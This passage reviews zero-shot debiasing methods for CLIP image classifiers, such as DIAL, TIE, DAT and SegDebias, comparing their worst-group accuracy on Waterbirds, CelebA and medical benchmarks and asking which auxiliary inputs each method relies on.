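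Real embeddings may have a milder form of this problem. In UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues found that 18.1% of all image pairs from different classes shared a background or added object, compared with 94.8% of the most similar of these pairs. If the same is true of Waterbirds, many neighbours of a waterbird on land will be landbirds on land. The neighbour test would then flag the waterbird if CLIP had classified it correctly, but miss it if CLIP had misclassified it as a landbird.

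Even so, the selection caught many errors with ViT-L/14. If waterbirds on land were plain CLIP's worst group, it misclassified 437 of the 642, and DIAL's worst-group accuracy of 68.69% implies that DIAL corrected at least 236 of these errors. Perhaps the average of the images predicted to be waterbirds represents waterbirds better than the prompt does. If so, assigning each image to the closest centre might already work well. Yalavarthi and colleagues don't report this baseline, which would show how much the autoencoder adds.

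### Choosing the settings without labels

Most of the earlier methods have settings that their developers chose with labelled images. DIAL instead tries combinations of $\alpha$, $\lambda$, $\omega$ and the number of neighbours, and keeps the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\bigl|\cos(h_i',t_1)-\cos(h_i',t_2)\bigr| .$$

Here $M$ is the set of flagged images, $h_i'$ is an edited embedding, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are prompts for opposite attribute values, such as "male" and "female". A low value means the edited embeddings are about equally similar to both prompts.

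This criterion doesn't measure whether the edit preserves class information. In the toy example, the criterion falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so the search would always choose the largest $\lambda$ in its range. Changing $\omega$ or the number of neighbours also changes which images are averaged, so a lower criterion value doesn't necessarily mean a better edit.

The search ranges may therefore matter a good deal. Yalavarthi and colleagues say they varied the ranges by dataset and backbone, but they don't give the ranges or explain how they chose them. The resulting $\lambda$ was 0.9 on Waterbirds, 0.5 or 0.6 on CelebA, 0.6 on FMoW, 0.4 on COVID-19 and 0.2 on ISIC. In August 2026, the official code page for *DIAL* still showed only "Coming Soon", so the ranges weren't available there either.

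### DIAL+: finding the attribute automatically

DIAL+ needs no attribute list. For each image, it sets each feature's activation to zero in turn and records the features whose removal changes CLIP's prediction. It then counts how often each recorded feature appears among the flagged images and treats the most frequent as spurious.

With two classes, removing a feature can change the prediction only if the feature supports the current answer. For the misclassified waterbird on land, removing "land" leaves (0.6, 0) and changes the answer to "waterbird", while removing "waterbird" does not change the answer. But if a flagged image was already classified correctly, the features that support its answer may describe the bird. DIAL+ is therefore likely to work only if most flagged images are misclassified.

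### Results on the five benchmarks

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompts | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% / 83.72% | 68.69% / 82.60% | 69.18% / 82.25% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% / 68.48% | 52.82% / 71.88% | 42.26% / 68.48% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% / 81.20% | 85.24% / 86.87% | 85.15% / 86.54% |
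| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% / 84.27% | 83.47% / 85.54% | 83.42% / 85.28% |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.21% / 70.21% | 68.42% / 70.71% | 65.45% / 68.93% |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% / 61.81% | 48.28% / 61.11% | 48.28% / 61.11% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06% / 26.02% | 19.90% / 26.09% | 19.24% / 26.23% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, but the COVID-19 gain probably comes from a single X-ray, and the FMoW gain is less than two points. On CelebA, DIAL scored less than one point higher than TIE with each backbone, although TIE had the true labels for the spurious attribute.

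The largest advantage over TIE was on ISIC, where TIE reached 65.87%. A very mild edit, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, raised worst-group accuracy there by 26 points and barely changed average accuracy. Many images must have been so close to the decision boundary that a small shift could reverse their classification.

The weak results are on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, where DIAL scored 52.82%, below Orth-Cali (54.99%) and Ideal Words (60.28%), which only averages a few prompts. DIAL+ barely improved on plain CLIP, from 41.37% to 42.26%. Both figures are consistent with a landbird group of 2,255 images, so the gain is about 20 more correct answers.

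Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. Choosing which images to edit doesn't seem to be the main obstacle with ViT-B/32, because editing every image gave 50.31%, slightly less than editing only the flagged ones. More likely, the selected features miss much of the background or include too much of the bird.

The edits also made image search results more balanced across groups. On FairFace with ViT-L/14, a measure of how unevenly groups appear in the top 1,000 results fell from 1.32 to 0.95 for age, 0.30 to 0.11 for sex and 0.61 to 0.32 for ethnicity.

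### Which parts of DIAL matter

Selecting which images to edit helped most on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where DIAL+ reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.18% with selection and 51.56% when it edited every image. In the other tests, some of which used DIAL and some DIAL+, selection added 0.3 to 2.5 points.

The two Waterbirds scores come from different groups. The lower one equals 331 correct answers out of 642, so it must belong to a waterbird group, while the higher one fits only a landbird group. Perhaps editing every image removed the water cues that had helped CLIP recognise waterbirds on water. Editing only selected images would leave many of those images unchanged.

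The text prompt adds very little to the attribution score. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 68.85% using only the difference in activation, about the same as with the full score, and 50.29% using only cosine similarity. However, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the Waterbirds test set, so a difference in activation between backgrounds is unlikely to come from the birds. The prompt might matter more on skewed data, as in the toy example.

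Results depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. Yalavarthi and colleagues also tried BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number of active features across a batch, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. The table gives worst-group accuracy with BiomedCLIP for the medical images and ViT-L/14 for the other images.

| Benchmark | Plain prompts | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
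|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.93% | 41.51% | 56.01% | 68.69% |
| CelebA | 73.35% | 84.44% | 84.44% | 85.24% |
| ISIC | 42.21% | 58.73% | 66.67% | 68.42% |
| COVID-19 | 44.83% | 20.69% | 34.48% | 48.28% |

The design hardly affects results on CelebA, but on COVID-19 both alternatives did worse than no editing. Comparing reconstruction errors is one possible way to choose an autoencoder without labels. On Waterbirds, autoencoders with errors of 0.44, 0.075 and 0.019 gave worst-group accuracies of 41.51%, 49.31% and 68.51%, respectively. But these autoencoders apparently also differed in design or training data, so reconstruction error may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

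Clearer features don't guarantee better results either. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* provides a score for how consistently a feature responds to one concept. Features averaged 0.56 in the autoencoder for ViT-B/32 and 0.43 in the one for ViT-L/14, yet DIAL did much better on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14.

Users can also train an autoencoder on the task's own unlabelled images. This worked on CelebA, where training on about 140,000 images gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.71%. Worst-group accuracy reached only 49.31% on Waterbirds, with about 4,600 images, and stayed at 18.16% on FMoW.

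### Larger backbones

Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested three larger models: the CLIP models ViT-H-14 and EVA02-E-14-plus, and SigLIP, which is closely related to CLIP but trained with a different loss. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy before and after DIAL.

| Benchmark | SigLIP | EVA02-E-14-plus | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.37% → 66.16% | 37.85% → 56.65% | 51.09% → 63.86% |
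| CelebA | 79.11% → 82.02% | 80.54% → 86.52% | 80.00% → 81.59% |
| FMoW | 25.18% → 25.60% | 15.97% → 16.70% | 19.44% → 19.90% |

All nine scores rose, and average accuracy never fell by more than half a point. But the gains on FMoW were tiny, and the Waterbirds gains were all well below the 37 points gained with ViT-L/14.

A larger model isn't necessarily less affected by the background. EVA02-E-14-plus started at 37.85% on Waterbirds, below the much smaller ViT-B/32. On FMoW, it had higher average accuracy than ViT-L/14 (29.62% against 26.02%) but lower accuracy on the worst region.

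### Editing inside the encoder, or editing the prompts

DIAL edits the final embedding, where the encoder has already mixed information about the bird and its surroundings. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) instead edited features inside ViT-B/32, using separate autoencoders for each layer. They used ground-truth labels for the spurious attribute to find the features that were more active on images with that attribute, then set those features to zero.

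On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.43% to 24.61%. It reached 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy on the other groups to drop by up to four points. So an autoencoder may fail to isolate the background even with true labels. The removal method may also have limited the gain, since Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projection worked better than setting activations to zero.

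On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues reversed the usual task by classifying sex, with hair colour as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. The best-performing layers were earlier for Waterbirds than for CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suspect that features spread across the picture, such as land and water, are easiest to separate before later layers combine them with other features, whereas a local feature such as blond hair can be separated later.

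SEM, by Guimard and colleagues, applies an autoencoder to the class prompts. It has 16,384 features and learned from 8.5 million captions. SEM gives each feature a relevance score $R_j$, the share of a set of neutral captions on which the feature is less active than on the class prompt. A second score, $B_j$, is high if the feature is specific to one value of the spurious attribute. With $z_j$ for the feature's activation and $m_j$ for its median activation on the neutral captions, the edit is

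$$z_j'=M_jz_j+(1-M_j)m_j,\qquad M_j=(1+R_j-B_j)^2 .$$

A feature moves towards its neutral level if it describes the background more than the bird ($M_j < 1$), and further from that level if it describes the bird more ($M_j > 1$).

With a higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14, SEM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 63.1% using an attribute list, and to 68.4% when it also used a language model's paraphrases of the class prompts. Orth-Proj reached 47.7%. With the paraphrases but no attribute list, SEM reached 52.3% on Waterbirds but lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 78.0% to 74.4%. Without an attribute list, SEM weakens features that seem irrelevant to the class name, and some of these may be useful.

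### SegDebias: altering the background itself

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) uses image segmentation instead of finding the background in the embedding. The user names the part of the image that defines the class, such as "bird" or "hair", but not the spurious attribute. An object detector finds this part, and a segmentation network marks its exact pixels. The Waterbirds experiments use Grounding DINO for detection and Segment Anything for segmentation, while the CelebA experiments use a segmentation network trained to label parts of faces.

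SegDebias then blanks out the target and changes the remaining pixels until CLIP finds them equally similar to every class prompt. With $x_{\text{bg}}$ for the image without its target, $f$ for the image encoder and $w_i$ for the class prompts, it looks for a change $\delta$, restricted to the background pixels, that solves

$$\min_\delta\sum_{i<j}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(f(x_{\text{bg}}+\delta),w_i\bigr)-\cos\bigl(f(x_{\text{bg}}+\delta),w_j\bigr)\Bigr]^2 .$$

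The search stops when all the similarities are within 0.001 of each other. SegDebias then pastes the bird back onto the altered background, and CLIP classifies the result. The search uses gradients through the image encoder, so the user needs access to the model, not just its embeddings.

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Plain prompts | SegDebias |
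|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% / 84.4% | 71.6% / 88.2% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 25.8% / 79.8% | 36.4% / 74.8% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.5% / 69.1% | 50.2% / 61.1% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8% / 87.6% | 81.6% / 85.1% |

The Waterbirds results with ViT-L/14 are good on both measures, but with the two smaller backbones average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points. With ViT-B/32, DIAL started from almost the same scores and did better on both. Wu and Cai attribute the lower average on CelebA to blond women, who they say make up 49% of the test images. But in the standard test set, 49% are women who aren't blond, and blond women make up 12%.

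Changing the background takes less than 70 milliseconds per image on an A100 data-centre GPU, so the 5,794 Waterbirds test images would take about seven minutes, apparently not counting detection and segmentation. Once DIAL has found the subspace, its edit is a single matrix multiplication.

Wu and Cai also tested simpler ways to remove the background, using ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Blanking it out gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5% and an average of 88.9%. If the two waterbird groups had similar accuracy, and the average weights all test images equally, CLIP recognised only about 57% of waterbirds but 98% of landbirds. Most of the remaining errors would then be waterbirds misclassified as landbirds because of a bias towards "landbird" that no longer depends on the original background.

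A blank area may itself favour one class, though. Placing the bird on random noise raised worst-group accuracy to 64.3%, and optimising the background raised it to 71.6%. Even an optimised background may favour one class once the bird is added back, because a vision transformer combines information from all parts of an image.

Segmentation also can't help when the class and the spurious attribute occupy the same pixels. In CelebA, the length and style of the hair that SegDebias preserves can suggest a person's sex. In chest X-rays, signs of the patient's sex may overlap with the lungs, and a ruler or hair can lie across a skin lesion. Wu and Cai leave abstract and entangled attributes to future work. FMoW would be harder still, because many of its classes are kinds of land use with no separate object to cut out, and the buildings can reveal the region.

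## What each method is given, and where to draw the line

Wu and Cai describe SegDebias as free of annotation because nobody has to label the images it classifies. But the network that finds the hair in CelebA photographs was presumably trained on faces whose parts other people had outlined. Other methods also have inputs that are easy to miss, and their developers disagree about which ones count as auxiliary labels.

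### The inputs side by side

An empty cell means the method doesn't need that input. Labeled images appear only in the label columns. "Yes" in the last column means the published settings differ between datasets.

| Method | Class labels | Spurious labels | Attribute list | Unlabelled task images | Language model | Other pretrained network | Settings per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
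| Plain prompts | | | | | | | |
| Group prompts | | | yes | | | | |
| Ideal Words | | | yes | | | | |
| PerceptionCLIP | | | yes | | optional | | yes |
| SAGE | | | | | | | |
| Orth-Proj | | | yes | | | | |
| Orth-Cali | | | yes | | | | |
| Spurious Subspace Mining | | | | yes | | captioning network, in one version | yes |
| RoboShot | | | | | yes | | |
| RoboShot, adapted | validation images | | | yes | yes | | yes |
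| PRISM-mini | | | | | yes | | |
| PRISM | | | | | yes | | yes |
| TIE | | test image and images for the scale | yes | | | | |
| TIE* | | | yes | yes | | | |
| DAT | reference images | reference images | yes | | | | yes |
| DAT* | reference images | | yes | | | | yes |
| BendVLM | | reference images | yes | | yes | | |
| FairerCLIP | validation images; training images optional | validation images | yes | yes | | | yes |
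| DIAL | | | yes | yes | | autoencoder | yes |
| DIAL+ | | | | yes | | autoencoder | yes |
| SEM | | | optional | | optional | autoencoder | |
| SegDebias | | | | | | detector and segmentation network | yes |

Only plain prompts and SAGE have empty rows, but SAGE's general templates are not always neutral. One of the 80 is "a sketch of the …", and sketches are one of the groups in PACS, so on that dataset the templates already include part of the spurious attribute.

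The last column matters because labels can influence the choice of settings even when the method itself never receives them. An and colleagues chose PerceptionCLIP's temperature for each dataset by measuring accuracy on labelled images. Molahasani and colleagues trained PRISM with a learning rate of 0.1 on Waterbirds and 0.01 on CelebA, but didn't say how they chose these values. A user with no images would have no obvious way to know that one task needs a learning rate ten times smaller than another.

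SAGE does better here because it uses one template per image on every dataset, even though five worked better on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. That default came from comparing results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the published comparison didn't include PACS or VLCS.

### What developers mean by "zero-shot"

Lu and colleagues require a zero-shot method to use no training, no labels and no language model. TIE uses the true labels of the spurious attribute, so by "labels" they must mean class labels. Their treatment of the scale confirms this, because they reject using class labels to set it as a violation of the zero-shot setting but let the same algorithm use the true background.

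It makes sense to treat class and background labels differently, because the class is what the classifier has to predict, and the background doesn't predict the class in the balanced Waterbirds test set. The ban on language models isn't strict, since Lu and colleagues used tools such as ChatGPT to write spurious prompts for datasets that a competing method's developers hadn't covered.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that DAT is zero-shot because its labelled reference images don't update any of the model's parameters. An appendix adds that the model never sees images from the target domain during training. By this reasoning, a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every labelled training image would also be zero-shot, since it has no parameters to update. They also cite a stricter definition, under which the model must classify images from classes it hasn't seen. DAT hardly meets that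 definition, since it stores 112 labelled images of waterbirds, one of the classes it has to identify.

In the same appendix, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue from precedent that their comparisons with earlier methods are fair. They note that TIE takes its scale from the training split, that PerceptionCLIP can use image retrieval and a language model to build its attribute list, and that the adapted version of RoboShot uses a small labelled validation set.

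These precedents are weaker than they look. For Waterbirds, TIE computes only two averages from its images, and An and colleagues wrote PerceptionCLIP's list by hand. The RoboShot scores in the DAT paper match those of the version without adaptation, which uses no images. So DAT and DAT* were the only methods in those comparisons that received class labels as an input.

Molahasani and colleagues divide methods in their results table by whether they use images, and they call PRISM "data-free" because it uses none. This division is practical, because medical images may be private and a new task may not have any images yet. But "image-free" would be more accurate, since PRISM's language model contains much information from its training text. The division also puts FairerCLIP trained without labels in the same group as methods that retrain a classifier on labelled images.

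*SAGE* objects to methods that rely on prior knowledge of the spurious attribute, and counts RoboShot and TIE* among them. RoboShot's user doesn't need this knowledge, because the language model supplies it. The objection is strongest where nobody has noticed the problem yet, since an attribute list can't include a cue that nobody suspects. It is less convincing for a familiar problem such as the coloured patches in ISIC, which a dermatologist who knows about them can describe in a minute. There is little reason to withhold that description from a classifier.

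Each of these definitions covers the developers' own method and excludes at least one competitor, except the one for DAT, which is broad enough to cover almost anything. This may not be deliberate, since people who design a method to avoid a certain input probably already thought that input was a problem. But it means readers can learn very little from the word "zero-shot" about what a method received.

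### DIAL's two groups

Yalavarthi and colleagues are more explicit, with separate table columns for additional data, class or spurious labels, and language models. PerceptionCLIP, RoboShot, TIE and TIE* each have a tick in at least one column and form the group with auxiliary information. The other group contains plain prompts, group prompts, Ideal Words, Orth-Cali, DIAL and DIAL+.

It makes sense to separate methods that use auxiliary labels from those that don't, because otherwise a reader might reject a label-free method for scoring below TIE, which is given the true background of every image. However, the placement of the boundary is a problem.

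Four of the six methods in the group without auxiliary information (group prompts, Ideal Words, Orth-Cali and DIAL) need an attribute list, so somebody has to know the spurious attribute. The tables have no column for this requirement. The captions mention that DIAL needs a list and DIAL+ doesn't, but the grouping doesn't reflect this difference.

The tick for PerceptionCLIP is also doubtful. Its scores in these tables come from Lu and colleagues' paper, which used the original developers' spurious prompts where these existed. For Waterbirds and CelebA, those prompts were a handwritten list. On the datasets where Lu and colleagues used ChatGPT, they used it for the other prompt-based methods too. The use of a language model therefore doesn't distinguish PerceptionCLIP from Ideal Words or Orth-Cali in these results.

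The treatment of TIE* is harder to defend. TIE* gets a tick for needing additional data to compute its scale, which on Waterbirds is two numbers, one for each background. DIAL computes much more from its images: a centre for each predicted class, every image's neighbours, and the average activations of thousands of features. It can't compute any of these from a single image.

TIE* does not need a separate training split, although its code reportedly uses one. It could compute the same averages from the test images, which DIAL appears to use and the user already has, so the difference in images is a weak reason to draw a line between the methods. Using the test images might even help TIE* on Waterbirds, because the mix of birds on each background is less skewed in the test set.

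DIAL also needs a sparse autoencoder trained on millions of other images, and the tables have no column for this either. Yalavarthi and colleagues could reply that the autoencoder is trained once per backbone and then works for any task, and that its training images have no class or spurious labels. This argument is especially strong for BiomedCLIP, because the autoencoder was trained on the same scientific figures as the model, which makes it more like an extra part of the pretrained model than task data.

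Much of this reply would also justify using a language model. RoboShot's language model was trained once, without labels from the task, and can be used with every backbone, whereas DIAL needs a new autoencoder for each. Yalavarthi and colleagues object that language models can be unreliable and that results depend on which one the user picks, but DIAL's results also depend heavily on the autoencoder's design.

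A language model adds outside knowledge about the task, such as where waterbirds live, while an autoencoder only reorganises what is already in the embedding. This difference matters to a researcher who wants to know how much CLIP's own embeddings can achieve, but less to a user, who has to download or query another network in either case.

Moving TIE* into DIAL's group would change first place in only two of the seven combinations of dataset and backbone. TIE* would replace Ideal Words on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 and DIAL on COVID-19, though its lead on COVID-19 is smaller than the effect of a single X-ray. DIAL or DIAL+ would stay first in the other five, so DIAL's good results don't depend on the questionable boundary between the groups.

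### Three standards of fairness

The strictest standard, equal inputs, allows comparisons only between methods that receive the same information. It is the right standard for claims about algorithms, such as whether translation works better than projection. Comparing TIE* with DIAL comes close to meeting it, but comparing TIE with RoboShot does not.

Applied literally, the standard leaves very few pairs of methods to compare. A more practical version fixes a set of inputs and includes every method that needs only some or all of them. Ideal Words can then be compared with TIE*, even though Ideal Words doesn't use the images.

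Under this version, DAT would have to be compared with stronger methods, because a user with its reference images could train a linear classifier on them. Radford and colleagues found that such classifiers usually beat prompts by a wide margin when they had plenty of labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare DAT only with methods that don't receive class labels, so we can't tell from their results whether DAT is a good way to use those labels.

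A second standard is to compare methods that require equal amounts of human annotation work. TIE needs a background label for every image it classifies, which comes to 5,794 labels for the Waterbirds test set, plus labels for the images used to set the scale. DAT needs 448 labels, two for each of its 224 stored images, no matter how many images the user classifies. TIE therefore requires more labels than DAT after a few hundred images.

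But the figure of 448 leaves out the work of finding those images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so an annotator would have had to go through the whole set to find them all. Labels also differ in the expertise they require. Almost anyone can recognise a lake, but telling a waterbird from a landbird takes some knowledge, and diagnosing pneumonia takes a doctor.

The third standard is equal availability at deployment, which depends on what the user has when a new image arrives. By this standard, TIE is realistic on some benchmarks but not others. A hospital's records normally state the patient's sex, and a satellite image normally comes with its location, so the spurious labels for COVID-19 and FMoW would usually be available without extra labeling. For Waterbirds and ISIC, somebody would have to look at every picture to record the background or the patch, and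 a person with the right training could record the class at the same time.

Someone choosing a method should first check which inputs are available, because a method can't be used without its inputs. Annotation cost matters when the user could pay for more labels.

### A hospital, a single photograph and a company

The best-performing method depends on the available inputs. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the methods Lu and colleagues tested, together with DAT, DAT*, DIAL and DIAL+, whose developers used the same starting scores. Nobody has published results for DIAL with ResNet-50.

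| Available inputs | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, with an attribute list or language model | Ideal Words, 64.17% | Ideal Words, 60.28% | Orth-Cali, 64.80% |
| The same, plus many unlabelled images | DIAL+, 69.18% | TIE*, 61.24% | Orth-Cali, 64.80% |
| The same, plus the true background of every image | TIE, 78.82% | TIE, 71.35% | Orth-Cali, 64.80% |
| Reference images with class and background labels | DAT, 83.33% | DAT, 75.08% | DAT, 75.08% |

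A hospital might have 50 chest X-rays, each labelled with the diagnosis and the patient's sex. DAT* and DAT have the highest worst-group accuracy on the COVID-19 benchmark, followed by TIE. But DAT used 40 reference images per group, or 160 in total. Fifty X-rays would give 12 or 13 per group if split evenly, but a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only five. That is fewer than the 10 neighbours DAT looks for, so the hospital would have to change the settings and couldn't rely on the published result.

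TIE would be easier to use. It needs only an average for each sex, which can be computed from 50 scans, and the sex of each new patient would be in the records. TIE therefore ranks first among the tested methods for this hospital, up from third, although its advantage over plain prompts on this benchmark is smaller than the standard error.

The hospital could instead use its scans to test several methods and keep the best. But with 12 or 13 scans in a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so the hospital could detect only a very large difference between methods.

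A birdwatcher with one photograph has no other images from which to compute averages or find neighbours. This rules out DIAL, DIAL+ and Spurious Subspace Mining, as well as TIE* unless someone publishes its scale. With these methods excluded, Ideal Words moves up from sixth place to first with ViT-L/14, and from fifth to first with ViT-B/32. The order also depends on the task, and on CelebA with ViT-L/14, RoboShot is the best single-image method. SAGE, PRISM and SegDebias would also work on one image, but they aren't in this set of results.

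The birdwatcher can also see whether the photograph shows land or water, which is the label TIE needs. Providing that label is impractical for a large collection but easy for one picture, so the birdwatcher could use TIE if the scale were public.

A company with a million unlabelled photographs can use TIE*, DIAL and DIAL+, but not DAT*, which still needs class labels. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ leads on Waterbirds, but with ViT-B/32 it falls 19 points behind TIE*. Without labels, the company can't reliably tell which result its own task will resemble.

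It may therefore be worth paying for some labels. TIE would need a million, whereas DAT might need only a few hundred, provided the company can find examples of the rare groups. CLIP could help by ranking the photographs by their similarity to a prompt such as "a waterbird on land", so that annotators check the likeliest matches first. But CLIP is most likely to miss the same unusual images it misclassifies, so a reference set built this way might leave out the cases the company needs.

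## How much accuracy the labels add

Comparing TIE and DAT with their starred variants helps show how much accuracy the labels add. Each variant replaces the true spurious labels with CLIP's guesses and leaves most of the method unchanged. Comparing TIE with DIAL can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two methods differ in much more than their labels.

### The same method with true and guessed labels

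The table gives worst-group accuracy with true spurious labels minus worst-group accuracy with guessed ones, in percentage points. The TIE scores come from Lu and colleagues, and the DAT scores come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Model | TIE minus TIE* | DAT minus DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 17.22 | 3.58 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 10.11 | 11.06 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 18.85 | 11.37 |
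| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 3.58 | 9.64 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 2.62 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 2.26 |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 4.76 | not tested |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 1.95 | −7.19 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 0.35 | 9.12 |

True labels add 10 to 19 points to TIE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds across the three CLIP backbones, but almost nothing on CelebA. The ISIC difference probably amounts to six lesions in a group of 126, and the COVID-19 groups are too small for either difference to mean much. Average accuracy changes less with true labels, rising by two to five points on Waterbirds and falling by 1.8 points on ISIC.

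On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between DAT and DAT* may reflect λ as well as the labels, because Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set λ to 10 for DAT and 1 for DAT*. A lower λ gives the reference images less influence, which could reduce accuracy even with perfect labels. But if they lowered λ because DAT* did worse at 10, the table understates how much accuracy the labels add. They report that DAT's results with ViT-L/14 are stable over a wide range of λ, so the setting may matter little for that backbone. On the other benchmarks, both versions use the same λ.

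### How well CLIP guesses the attribute

The obvious explanation for the pattern is that CLIP recognises a person's sex more reliably than a background. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, using prompts such as "a photo of a bird on water". In the group where it was least accurate, CLIP with ViT-L/14 correctly identified 72.0% of the backgrounds in Waterbirds and 97.1% of the sexes in CelebA. With ResNet-50, it scored 68.1% and 95.8%. Clustering the embeddings, which needs no attribute list, reached only 17.9% and 62.4% with ViT-L/14.

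If every wrong guess caused an error, TIE*'s accuracy would be about TIE's accuracy multiplied by the share of correct guesses.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Correct guesses | TIE | Product | TIE* as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 72.0% | 78.82% | 56.8% | 61.60% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 68.1% | 52.96% | 36.1% | 34.11% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 97.1% | 84.60% | 82.1% | 81.98% |
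| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 75.32% | 72.2% | 75.30% |

The product is within five points of the measured score in all four cases. The agreement is partly luck, since the two teams used different prompts and the worst group isn't always the same one. But wrong guesses are clearly common enough on Waterbirds to explain TIE*'s losses there, and rare enough on CelebA to explain why it loses so little.

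The papers on TIE, DAT and DIAL don't report how often CLIP predicts the attribute correctly on ISIC, COVID-19 or FMoW. The FMoW results show that a small difference in accuracy between using true and predicted attributes doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are good. TIE gains only 2.1 points over plain prompts there even with the true regions, so there is little gain for wrong predictions to erase. DAT gains 9.7 points with the true regions but loses nearly all of that gain with predicted ones.

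The value of the labels also depends on the wording of the attribute prompts. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, TIE's lead over TIE* was 14.90 points when the prompts were the bare attribute names, and 2.03 points with "A photo with a spurious feature" before the name. DAT* with ViT-L/14 scored 82.09% with the bare words "land" and "water", about a point below DAT, but 68.69% with "ground" and "fluid". Good wording can therefore provide most of the benefit of the labels, but the best wording varies. Bare names were the best choice for DAT* with ViT-L/14 and the worst for TIE* with ViT-B/32, so a user would need some labelled images to tell which wording works.

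### Labelling only some of the images

Lu and colleagues also tested TIE on Waterbirds with only some of the backgrounds labelled. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to recognise backgrounds from between 100 and 1,000 labelled images, then gave TIE its predictions for the remaining images. With the ViT-B/32 backbone, worst-group accuracy rose with the number of labels, and with 1,000 it came close to the 71.35% that TIE reached with every true label.

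In the Waterbirds training split, the type of bird is spuriously correlated with the background, so the ResNet-18 might have learned to predict a water background whenever the picture contained a waterbird. A random 1,000 of those images would include only about 12 counterexamples, waterbirds on land. The good result suggests that the correlation did little harm, perhaps because the background fills most of the picture.

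Training a linear classifier on CLIP's own embeddings instead might require far fewer labels, since You and colleagues found that the backgrounds are already well separated there. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

### The methods side by side

The next table orders the methods roughly by the information they receive. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 with plain prompts and then with the method, both from the same paper. The plain-prompt scores vary, so a difference of a few points between rows from different papers means little.

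| Information used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | SAGE | 27.6% → 47.8% | 74.0% → 83.9% |
| Attribute list | Group prompts | 31.93% → 10.44% | 73.35% → 68.94% |
| Attribute list | PerceptionCLIP | 31.93% → 54.12% | 73.35% → 78.70% |
| Attribute list | Orth-Cali | 31.93% → 58.56% | 73.35% → 77.69% |
| Attribute list | Ideal Words | 31.93% → 64.17% | 73.35% → 76.67% |
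| Language model | RoboShot | 31.93% → 45.17% | 73.35% → 82.61% |
| Language model | PRISM | 36.4% → 84.2% | 72.8% → 84.0% |
| Segmentation network | SegDebias | 45.3% → 71.6% | 72.8% → 81.6% |
| Unlabelled images, attribute list | TIE* | 31.93% → 61.60% | 73.35% → 81.98% |
| Unlabelled images, autoencoder | DIAL+ | 31.93% → 69.18% | 73.35% → 85.15% |
| Unlabelled images, autoencoder, attribute list | DIAL | 31.93% → 68.69% | 73.35% → 85.24% |
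| Unlabelled images, list of nouns | Spurious Subspace Mining | 44.2% → 69.0% | 72.8% → 85.1% |
| Unlabelled images, captioning network | Spurious Subspace Mining | 44.2% → 79.4% | 72.8% → 82.2% |
| True spurious label of every image | TIE | 31.93% → 78.82% | 73.35% → 84.60% |
| Class labels of reference images | DAT* | 31.93% → 79.75% | 73.35% → 84.93% |
| Class and spurious labels of reference images | DAT | 31.93% → 83.33% | 73.35% → 84.94% |
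| Both labels for validation images | FairerCLIP | 45.3% → 78.1% | 72.8% → 86.1% |
| The same, plus class labels for training | FairerCLIP | 45.3% → 86.0% | 72.8% → 85.2% |

On CelebA, the best methods without image labels now perform about as well as those that use them. DIAL, DIAL+ and one version of Spurious Subspace Mining all score slightly above TIE and DAT, though by less than the standard error of nearly three points. With ViT-B/32, DIAL also scores about the same as TIE and about five points above DAT.

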